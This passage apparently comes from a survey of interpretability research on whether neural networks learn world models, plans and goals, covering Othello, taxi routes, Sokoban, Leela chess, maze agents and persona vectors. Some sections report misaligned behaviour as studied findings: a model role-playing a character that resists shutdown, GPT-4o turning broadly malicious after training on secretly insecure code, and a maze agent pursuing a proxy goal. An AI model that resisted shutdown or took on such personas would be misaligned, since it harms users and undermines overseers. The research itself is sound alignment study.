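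These networks did well on the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. The turn they predicted as most likely was legal almost every time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

The new test, sequence compression, starts with two different partial journeys that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are possible after both. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%, and it fails the test if it accepts a continuation after only one of the journeys. A companion test, sequence distinction, checks whether the network distinguishes journeys that have reached different states.

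The researchers also introduced detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let the network continue from there. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
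| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The compression test can penalize a network for predicting well. When street lengths vary, a driver's earlier turns are evidence about which streets are slow, so an ideal predictor might expect different turns from two drivers at the same intersection. The same applies to chess, where one game can reach a position through strong play and another through weak play. But in a random walk, earlier turns should be much less useful for predicting later ones, and the network trained on random walks still failed the test for about half of the states.

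The detours are stronger evidence, because the network only has to keep choosing streets that exist. When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest paths. A probe could read the location correctly from this network nine times out of ten, but the network still chose streets that don't exist after detours took it off familiar kinds of routes. The network trained on random walks handled detours well despite its mediocre compression score, so failing the compression test does not always lead to bad behaviour.

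Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well and kept producing near-perfect games after detours, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the detours began. Random data may teach more of the structure because it covers situations that experts avoid. The amount of data also differed greatly in both domains, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the taxi network trained on altered street lengths saw about ten times as many routes as the one trained on true shortest paths and did no better.

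The researchers found a similar gap in eight language models of the time, which they tested on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left exactly the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible.

### How near-perfect prediction can hide a missing state

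Vafa and colleagues prove that a network must have recovered the rules completely if, at every point in a sequence, it accepts every legal next item and no illegal one. They also show that this inference fails badly when the predictions are only nearly right. In their example, a version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random uses no information about the board, but with columns 1,000 discs high, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

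The random program does well on a test of single moves because most positions allow the same next moves, so the state usually makes no difference. To tell two positions apart, we may have to follow the game until a column fills up in one and not in the other. The compression and distinction tests look for continuations where the state matters, and the random program fails them completely.

### From orbits to forces

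Another way to test for a world state is to give the network a new task that depends on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a little more training to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r.

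After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. It was then fine-tuned on the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems. An automatic search for a formula that described its output gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

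The comparison favours the second model. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network may have had no way to learn that mass, which the formula requires. This could explain why it missed the exact law in other solar systems. It is a weaker explanation for our own, where each planet's mass is fixed and the network had seen some of the true forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) discusses the same result and says the reason for the failure is still unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention that building Newton's laws of motion into the network's architecture did recover the law.

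In a more general test from the same paper, the researchers gave every Othello board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a small sample of games with these labels, and looked at how the networks labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this measure, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. For giving different positions different labels, the scores were 0.624 and 0.843 respectively. By these measures, learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer generalise by board position.

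The trained networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. The network had recovered the parts of the board it needed for its original task.

This doesn't contradict the results of editing Othello-GPT, because those edits changed the board represented inside a network doing the task it was trained for. Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels can use any information in the activations, and some of it may be easier to use than the board. The networks in the later study were probably also less accurate, since it reports that their top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT.

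### Othello-GPT as many local rules

The grouping by legal moves fits the idea that Othello-GPT applies many local rules instead of working out the board and then checking which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of this. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. This still happened when they required the probes to read only the squares that made each move legal.

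Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simple rule might be enough. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network could combine "this square is empty" with something like "it is surrounded by my discs". But the network's internal representation of the board still mattered at this stage, because editing it reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. They conclude that the network probably contains several mechanisms for the same task. jylin04 and colleagues went further in 2024, describing the computations of a GPT model trained on Othello as a "bag of heuristics". Vafa and colleagues cite this in support of their own results.

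Both accounts could be right. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends only on the lines of discs running out from the square being played. A network with a separate rule for each line could therefore produce the probe results and respond correctly to edits. It could even handle impossible boards, because each rule would depend only on its own line. The difference should show up on tasks that need the whole board at once, such as deciding which colour has more discs. In the 2025 study, networks that scored better on the random-label test also did better on such tasks.

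### Why a represented state is not yet an agent

Most of these studies found state representations, not world models in the strict sense, though several use the term "world model". Othello-GPT's activations contain the current board, and probes can also read which discs the last move flipped, but neither is a prediction of what would happen after each possible next move.

Even a complete world model would not select actions by itself. Othello-GPT was trained on random games, and a perfect predictor of those games would give every legal move equal probability, whether or not it helped to win. Editing a square in the model's internal board changes which moves it predicts. The same edit would also affect a planner that used the board to look for a winning move, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model is planning or only predicting legal moves.

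Training a network on purposeful play doesn't settle whether it is trying to win. Li and colleagues measured how much each square's represented state affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the one trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it took strategy into account. But a network has to take strategy into account to predict expert moves, whether or not it is trying to win. Karvonen's chess network seems to have played weakly when the earlier moves looked weak.

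The taxi networks have the opposite combination. The one trained on shortest paths behaves as if its goal were to reach its destination, but it has a poor internal map. Its behaviour stops looking purposeful when it faces a detour, where a system that chose turns based on where they lead would find another route. Better evidence of an agent would be a representation of future moves or their outcomes that affects the network's current move.

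## Planning and search inside game-playing networks

Some of the clearest evidence that networks represent future moves comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game on a small grid with walls, boxes and target squares. The player walks one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. One bad push near the start can ruin a level that takes dozens of moves, so a player who always makes the push that looks best right now will often fail.

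In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network that became very good at Sokoban through reinforcement learning, although they gave it no simulator of the game or search procedure. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. In the version that later researchers studied, three layers update this memory three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a "tick".

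An experimenter can force the network to stand still at the start of a level while it keeps processing the board. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six of these "thinking steps" let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels, with the largest gains on longer levels. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the network without that time put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which earned an easy reward but lost it the level.

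The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles, most of them near the start of a level. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of cases. The cycles therefore seem to give the network extra computing time. A probe could barely detect from the activations whether the network was in a cycle, so training may have produced this habit without the network representing it internally.

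Extra time would also help a network that follows a rule of thumb but needs several ticks to carry information across the board. Researchers have to look inside the network to rule this out. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, and search as considering many plans, evaluating them by their predicted outcomes and picking the best. A plan that researchers can read from the activations might not affect any move, and even if it does, the network might not have compared it with other plans.

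### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan made up of facts about individual squares. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The answer to each question could be up, down, left, right or never. The answers depend on what the network does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each level had ended.

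They trained linear probes to predict the answers from the 32 activations that a layer stores for a square. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than baseline probes trained on the board as the network receives it. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the baseline probes a lot but hardly helped the probes on the activations. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square at that square's own place in memory.

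When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked, or a box's route switched to a different target. Routes also formed in levels with no player in them. These are selected examples, which Bush and colleagues present as qualitative evidence.

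Bush and colleagues also measured how the arrows changed during five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. Bush and colleagues treat this accuracy as the quality of the plan, but it measures how well the arrows match what the network later does, so a bad plan would also score well if the network stuck to it. Taufeeque and colleagues' results are some evidence that the plan itself improves, because in their copy of the network the success rate and the coverage of the arrows both rose with thinking time.

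Evidence from the course of training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The copies whose plans probes could read well also gained the most from extra thinking time.

Together, these results establish that a plan is present. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a Sokoban network with a different architecture and from a simplified version of Pac-Man. It is not yet known whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

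### Making the network follow another plan

To find out whether the network uses the plan, both teams edited the plan and checked whether the moves changed. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In 200 levels the player had to walk to the boxes, and in another 200 a box had to reach a target. Without edits, the network took the short route.

Each probe has a list of 32 numbers for each answer, and adding the list for "never" to a square's activations pushes them towards that answer. At every step, Bush and colleagues added the "never" list to squares along the short route. They also added the list for a direction pointing along the long route, until the network had followed it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with lists from random probes.

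| Edited layer | Player takes the long way | With random lists | Box takes the long way | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success rate varied widely between random probes. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can steer the network away from it. The box edits in layer 3 are the cleanest result because random edits there almost never worked.

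Taufeeque and colleagues' edits changed the direction of a move instead of blocking a route, so they are less open to the objection that "never" simply acts like a wall, which the network gets around without using a plan. They made the smallest change to the activations that made the probe output a chosen direction for a box, and the network followed the new direction 43.7% of the time. The figure rises to 77.8% when only one of the three alternative directions has to work. Much of the gap comes from edits that would have left a box permanently stuck against a wall, which the network did not follow. Something in the network evidently overrides plans with obviously disastrous results.

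The plan seems to be mainly about the boxes and only secondarily about the player. Edits to the player's direction worked at most 20.7% of the time in ordinary levels, though they worked well where the boxes didn't determine which way the player should go. In one level with two equally good routes to a box, the unedited network took three steps along one, turned back and took the other. A single edit on the first step made it stick to one route.

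In another edit, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed an awkward route for the first four steps of an almost empty level. The network followed it for those steps, then switched to a simpler route with fewer turns. This suggests that the network was doing more than replaying a stored sequence of moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their evidence for a plan that causes behaviour conclusive, which seems fair for these networks.

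The case for search is weaker. The researchers' probes gave very little evidence of it, finding neither two plans represented at the same time nor any value attached to a plan that might be used to choose between them. The researchers still conclude that the network very probably does search, based on the probes together with its behaviour, such as its gains from thinking time. However, they could not rule out heuristics that unfold over several steps.

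### How the network builds and chooses a route

The same group later worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They examined all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number per square of the board, and found that they could read the plan from these numbers without probes. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They labelled 59 channels as carrying the path of a box, the path of the player or a mixture of directions.

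To check the labels, the researchers stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Blocking the 59 path channels in this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while blocking the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they also blocked 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

A route starts when weights that respond to boxes, targets and the player switch on a few path values beside them. Other weights then copy each value to the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a route from growing. The copying weights also carry these values back along the route, which erases its last few squares and allows another route to replace it.

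The copying weights encode where a push will move a box, so they are part of a world model in the strict sense. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of these weights to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They multiplied the weights by 1.4 to stabilise longer routes.

The network can also represent two routes at once, which the earlier study had failed to find. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared in the path channels. Values for different directions on the same square suppress each other, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both routes stayed active. This shows that alternative routes compete and that the competition determines which one the network chooses.

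It is less clear whether the network evaluates routes by their outcomes. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the path values do not encode route length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Built-in biases, such as a slight preference for down over right, break ties. The procedure is closer to choosing the first route completed than to comparing scores, although in Sokoban it will often pick the better route.

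Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the Sokoban network is an agentic mesa-optimiser. They compare its path values to a value function, because targets add positive values to a route and obstacles add negative ones. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an explicitly represented objective. The network represents targets and dead ends explicitly, but its preference for short routes exists only in the speed at which routes grow. It therefore meets the definition on a generous reading, but only partly on a strict one.

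Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered, and they could not label 21 of its channels. But they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points. The caveat about multi-step heuristics now seems partly a matter of wording, since a procedure that extends routes, erases blocked ones and lets the rest compete could reasonably be called either a heuristic or planning.

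### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder case because an opponent also moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program. The researchers removed the search and kept the policy network, a 15-layer transformer that takes one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. This network's training data came from an earlier model's searches, so it had learned to reproduce the results of looking ahead, although nobody had built look-ahead into it.

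In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move. A network that chose the sacrifice by looking ahead should contain information about the rook's move to h4 before it makes any move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on an altered version, for example with one piece added or removed. They picked alterations that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied the activations for a single square at a single layer from the altered run into the original run. If the right move became much less likely, the choice had depended on information held at that square.

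The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the destination of the first move mattered most in the late layers. In the middle layers, the destination of the third move became unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

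The researchers also traced how information about the third move reaches the first. A transformer's attention heads copy information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head in layer 12 often copies from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads connect squares according to how particular pieces move. Blocking the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network's choice therefore depends on what a piece could do after a move that has not yet been played.

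A probe on Leela predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, while probes on a network with random weights reached only 15% for that move's destination. Both figures come from about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, which Jenner and colleagues selected from an initial 900,000. The results establish that Leela represents and uses a future move in many difficult positions, but they provide little evidence about ordinary ones. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

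*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh was close to the limit, since probe accuracy was low, though still higher than a random network's. The results depended heavily on the pattern of destination squares. The layer-12 head seemed to respond to the same patterns whether they occurred early or late in a line, which suggests one general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each move.

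Probes could recover some information about the opponent's replies, but patching the replies' destination squares had no significant direct effect unless one of Leela's own moves used the same square. This is puzzling because a player who looked ahead but ignored the replies would play badly. Jenner and colleagues suggest two plausible explanations: the reply is often obvious in these positions, or hiding the opponent's best reply does not make Leela's first move look any worse.

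Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This shows that both futures affect the decision. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so making one first move less likely automatically makes the other more likely. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

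### A solution that the network does not play

Even a plan that affects the output may not determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but the full network played a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", about 46% of which end in checkmate.

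With 15 layers, the right move could sometimes rank first by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The destination of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers, and the same attention head carried the information back. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. Leela has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move that Leela chose.

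The right move in these puzzles usually involves a sacrifice, and the network usually replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They estimated which change in the activations would make Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and applied it at layer 13. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

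With the same edit, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the edit does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It probably makes the network play more aggressively in general, which chess puzzles tend to reward. The result still supports the idea that a preference for safety competes with look-ahead, but it does not show exactly how the network implements that preference.

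When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put 93.1% of its weight on the right move on average, so the training objective does not explain the network's errors. The network seems to have learned a habit that works in most games and applied it to positions where it fails. An observer who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it controlled the move would wrongly predict Leela's moves in these positions.

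### Competing goals in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) had already described competing influences in a simpler network. It had been trained with reinforcement learning to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found activations that tracked the cheese's position, and by editing them they could partly redirect the network to other places.

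Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example assumes that a network learns either the intended goal or a substitute. The maze network seems to have learned both, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. An analyst who fitted a single goal to its behaviour would get different answers from different samples of mazes. The edits show that the network uses a representation of the cheese's location, which is closer to a goal than a map of the board is. They do not show that it plans a route, because a network that moved towards the marked location whenever it could would also respond to these edits.

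### Optimisation without an agent

A network can also optimise something internally without trying to bring anything about. In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, and described this as mesa-optimisation. Suppose that the input pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4.2, and then asks what goes with 3. The best multiplier Φ is the one that minimises

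½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4.2 − 2Φ)²,

which is 2.08, so the prediction is 6.24. Training fixed the network's weights long before these examples arrived, so the network has to do the fitting in its activations.

In-context regression meets much of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it has an objective (the squared error) and a process that finds a good solution. But the error depends only on examples already in the input, which the network's outputs cannot change. Taufeeque and colleagues make a similar point in their later Sokoban paper, saying that in-context regression does not amount to agentic behaviour.

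In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built the optimisation explicitly into a layer, which solves a regression of this kind at every position in a text, penalising large weights and counting older items less. The layer uses a standard iterative solver, which can take more steps on some inputs than on others. In language models with up to a billion parameters, it predicted text better than other recurrent designs did. This shows that internal optimisation can be useful for prediction, but not that ordinary transformers learn to do it, because the designers built the solver in.

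Unlike both of these, the Sokoban network represents routes made up of pushes it has not yet made, and a wall in the way of a push changes which one it makes next. A regression solver does nothing similar, however well it optimises, because none of its quantities represents an action or its result.

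## Sequence models that imitate agents

A network that only predicts recorded behaviour may still need to represent goals, even though it has no moves of its own to plan, because goals help to predict what people do. Suppose that Ann and Bob often walk past the same fork in the road. Ann likes the café on the left and goes left with probability 0.9. Bob prefers the library on the right and goes left with probability 0.2. A network has to predict a list of moves made by one of them. It isn't told who made them, and Ann and Bob are equally likely.

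Before the first move, the chance of a left turn is 0.55. Suppose the walker then goes left twice. Ann does this with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and Bob with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so the probability that the walker is Ann is 0.81/0.85, or 0.95. The chance that the next move is also left is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.87. A network that ignores the earlier moves and keeps predicting 0.55 has an average penalty of 0.62 on this third move, compared with 0.39 for one that infers who is walking. Training therefore favours inferring who is walking, even though the data doesn't label the walkers.

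The network can represent Ann's goal in this way without having the goal itself, because its training doesn't reward it for getting the walker to the café. If the walker turns right on the third move, the probability that the walker is Ann falls from 0.95 to 0.72, and the network adjusts its prediction of the next move.

In this small example, the network could make the best prediction without representing the goal, because a count of left and right turns is enough. Representing the goal becomes more useful if the café moves, because someone who wants coffee will then take a different road, which the network can't predict from the old count.

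### Agent models, simulators and role play

Jacob Andreas applied this reasoning to text in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). The documents in a training set contradict one another, so the set as a whole expresses no coherent beliefs. But the author of a single document usually has fairly consistent beliefs and aims, and inferring them makes the rest of the document easier to predict. Andreas claimed that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models produce.

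One of his examples was a network that OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict product reviews character by character. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This supports both of his claims, although liking a product is much simpler than having a plan or a long-term aim.

In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such models simulators. The laws of physics govern a mouse looking for cheese but don't have its goal, and janus thought that a language model similarly need not share the goals of its characters. On this view, a good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. Karvonen's chess network fits this account, since it seems to have played weakly when the earlier moves were weak.

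In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds preferred the idea of role play, which they illustrated with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start, but a language model need not. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. They concluded that the model maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on, much as the probabilities of Ann and Bob change with each move.

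They did not think this made the characters harmless. If a model that can send emails or run code plays a character who resists being switched off, the results could be the same as if the model really wanted to survive. The account also leaves open whether the network behind the characters has aims of its own. Answering that question requires evidence from activations and from training.

### Persona directions and the effect of further training

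In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for character traits in the activations of chat models. They asked a model the same questions with instructions to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, and with instructions to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a vector for the trait, and adding this vector made the model show the trait more strongly. Further training on flawed data moved the activations along these vectors, and the size of the shift closely tracked how strongly the trait appeared afterwards.

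These experiments show that some of a character's traits have compact representations that causally affect the model's behavior, but not that the model represents the character's goals. For example, a vector that makes a model more flattering could work by changing its choice of words, without the model representing the user's approval as an outcome to bring about.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training on a narrow task can change a model's whole apparent character. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must come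 from the context, which changes what the code implies about its author.

Marks and colleagues explain this as persona selection. Pretraining teaches a model many characters, and further training makes the characters who would give the training answers more probable. Someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious in other ways than someone who writes it for a class. A team at OpenAI found related evidence in 2025, when they identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

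This is good evidence that training can select a character the model already represents, but weaker evidence that training does only that, because the same training could also build new habits that aren't part of any character.

### When a model takes its own output as evidence

When a model generates text or actions, it conditions on what it has already produced. Suppose the network trained on Ann and Bob chooses the moves itself. It first goes left with probability 0.55. If it goes left and treats this as evidence about the walker, the probability that the walker is Ann rises to 0.82, and the probability of another left turn rises to 0.77. After enough moves, about half of its runs will settle into Ann's behaviour and half into Bob's.

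This is correct if the goal is to produce realistic records, because every real record has the same walker throughout. A network that ignored its own moves would keep going left 55% of the time, which neither Ann nor Bob does.

A model that imitates people's recorded actions makes an error when those people had information the model lacks, like the bandit players who knew which arm was better. The model treats a move that it made by chance as evidence of what those people knew.

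*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes this self-delusion, which here affects the model's belief about who is acting. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. A model can learn to do this if it chooses actions during training and an expert shows it the right next action. Training on recordings alone doesn't teach this, because every action in them came from someone who already had the information. A language model that starts an answer in an expert's tone may similarly become overconfident, because in its training text that tone usually came from people who knew the answer.

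### Subgoals inside an action predictor

With Ann and Bob, counting turns worked as well as inferring a goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where counting would fail. An agent on a 7 × 7 grid had to visit coloured squares in a set order. The positions of the colours, the walls and the agent changed in every episode, so the same goal required different moves each time. The agent had up to 100 steps, and stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode.

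The researchers calculated shortest paths for 16 such tasks and trained a six-layer transformer to predict the moves. The data contained no rewards and no indication of which colours the agent was trying to reach. Each task had three subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours visited one after the other. A second set of tasks used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", on a 4 × 4 grid. A recurrent network predicted the ant's actions, which were forces on eight joints.

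Linear probes on the transformer could partly identify the agent's current subgoal. Their accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Some errors are unavoidable because an agent's first steps often fit several destinations. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved further, as expected if the network was inferring the subgoal from behaviour.

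To test whether these representations could control behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and inserted a small linear controller halfway through it. The controller changes the activations e at each step by

e ← e + Ue,

where U is a matrix of learned numbers. They trained one matrix per subgoal, using the true labels, and then switched between matrices at the right moments. On the grid, the test task consisted of six subgoals instead of three, and none of its steps from one subgoal to the next had occurred in the training tasks. The controlled network still completed it with a high success rate.

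Each matrix can only apply a fixed linear change, so it probably doesn't compute routes around walls by itself. It seems to set the destination, and later layers then compute the moves. This would also explain why control worked best in the middle of the network, even though probes could still read the subgoal in nearly all the later layers. A change of destination in the last layers may come too late to affect the choice of move.

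#### Finding the subgoals without labels

The researchers then built a "metacontroller", which had to discover useful matrices without any labels. It reads the network's activations, proposes a short code z̃ for a new matrix, and decides how far to replace the code in use:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.

The new code replaces the old one only when β is 1; when β is 0, the old code is kept. Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into a matrix U, which is written into the activations as before. During training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recorded episode, including future steps. It was trained to improve the frozen network's predictions while passing on as little information as possible.

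After training, β was close to 0 most of the time and jumped to about 1 when the recorded agent moved on to a new subgoal. The metacontroller had received no information about when the subgoals changed and no penalty for switching often. In the ant's world, the codes also still had some of the same effect in new situations. A code that had taken the ant to one colour in earlier layouts raised the ant's success at reaching that colour in new ones from 23% to 36%. For a step between colours that never occurred in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes steer the ant, but not reliably, so the timing of the switches is stronger evidence than the content of the codes.

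#### Learning from rare rewards

The hardest test was learning from a single reward at the end of a completed task. The pretrained network produced a successful sequence by chance only about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning on its moves failed. Kobayashi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the codes, using a new policy that had no access to future steps. The policy chose a code, the network carried it out for several steps, and the policy chose again when the switch opened. This method reached a high success rate in both environments, while none of the alternatives they tried succeeded within a million episodes.

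One alternative picked a new code at every step. At first it succeeded more often than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it did not improve. Choosing among destinations therefore helps exploration, but the policy also has to keep each choice long enough to learn which choices led to the reward.

#### What the pretrained network contributed

The metacontroller's design, with its codes and switch, might itself have created the subgoals. To test this, the researchers trained the metacontroller and the network together instead of freezing the network, using many settings of the penalty on information. With the frozen network, a range of settings produced switches that matched the subgoals, and a small increase in information in that range improved the predictions a lot. With joint training, most settings led to a single switch at the start of the episode, and reinforcement learning on the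 resulting codes had a success rate close to zero.

The design alone therefore does not produce subgoals, but the two environments support slightly different conclusions. On the grid, the jointly trained network started from random weights, so it lacked both pretraining and freezing. The ant's network started from its pretrained weights and still lost the structure, which shows that pretraining is not enough unless the network stays frozen. On the grid, controllers trained with labels generally worked better in networks that had been pretrained for longer, which supports the view that the structure comes from pretraining.

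Without a controller, the network predicts where the recorded agent is going. When a controller sets the code, the same weights move the ant or the grid agent towards a chosen colour. The network has learned how to pursue each subgoal but does not choose among them, so it is closer to a goal-conditioned policy with no goal specified than to an agent with its own goals.

### Treating a distribution as an agent

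In the work described so far, a network that is unsure who is acting averages the predictions for each candidate. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when several agents inside a network could instead combine into one that benefits them all. They define an agent as a probability distribution P_i over outcomes. Its utility for an outcome o is log P_i(o), so it most prefers the outcome it considers most probable.

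They combine agents by logarithmic pooling. The pooled distribution is

P(o) = (1/Z) · Π_i P_i(o)^β_i,

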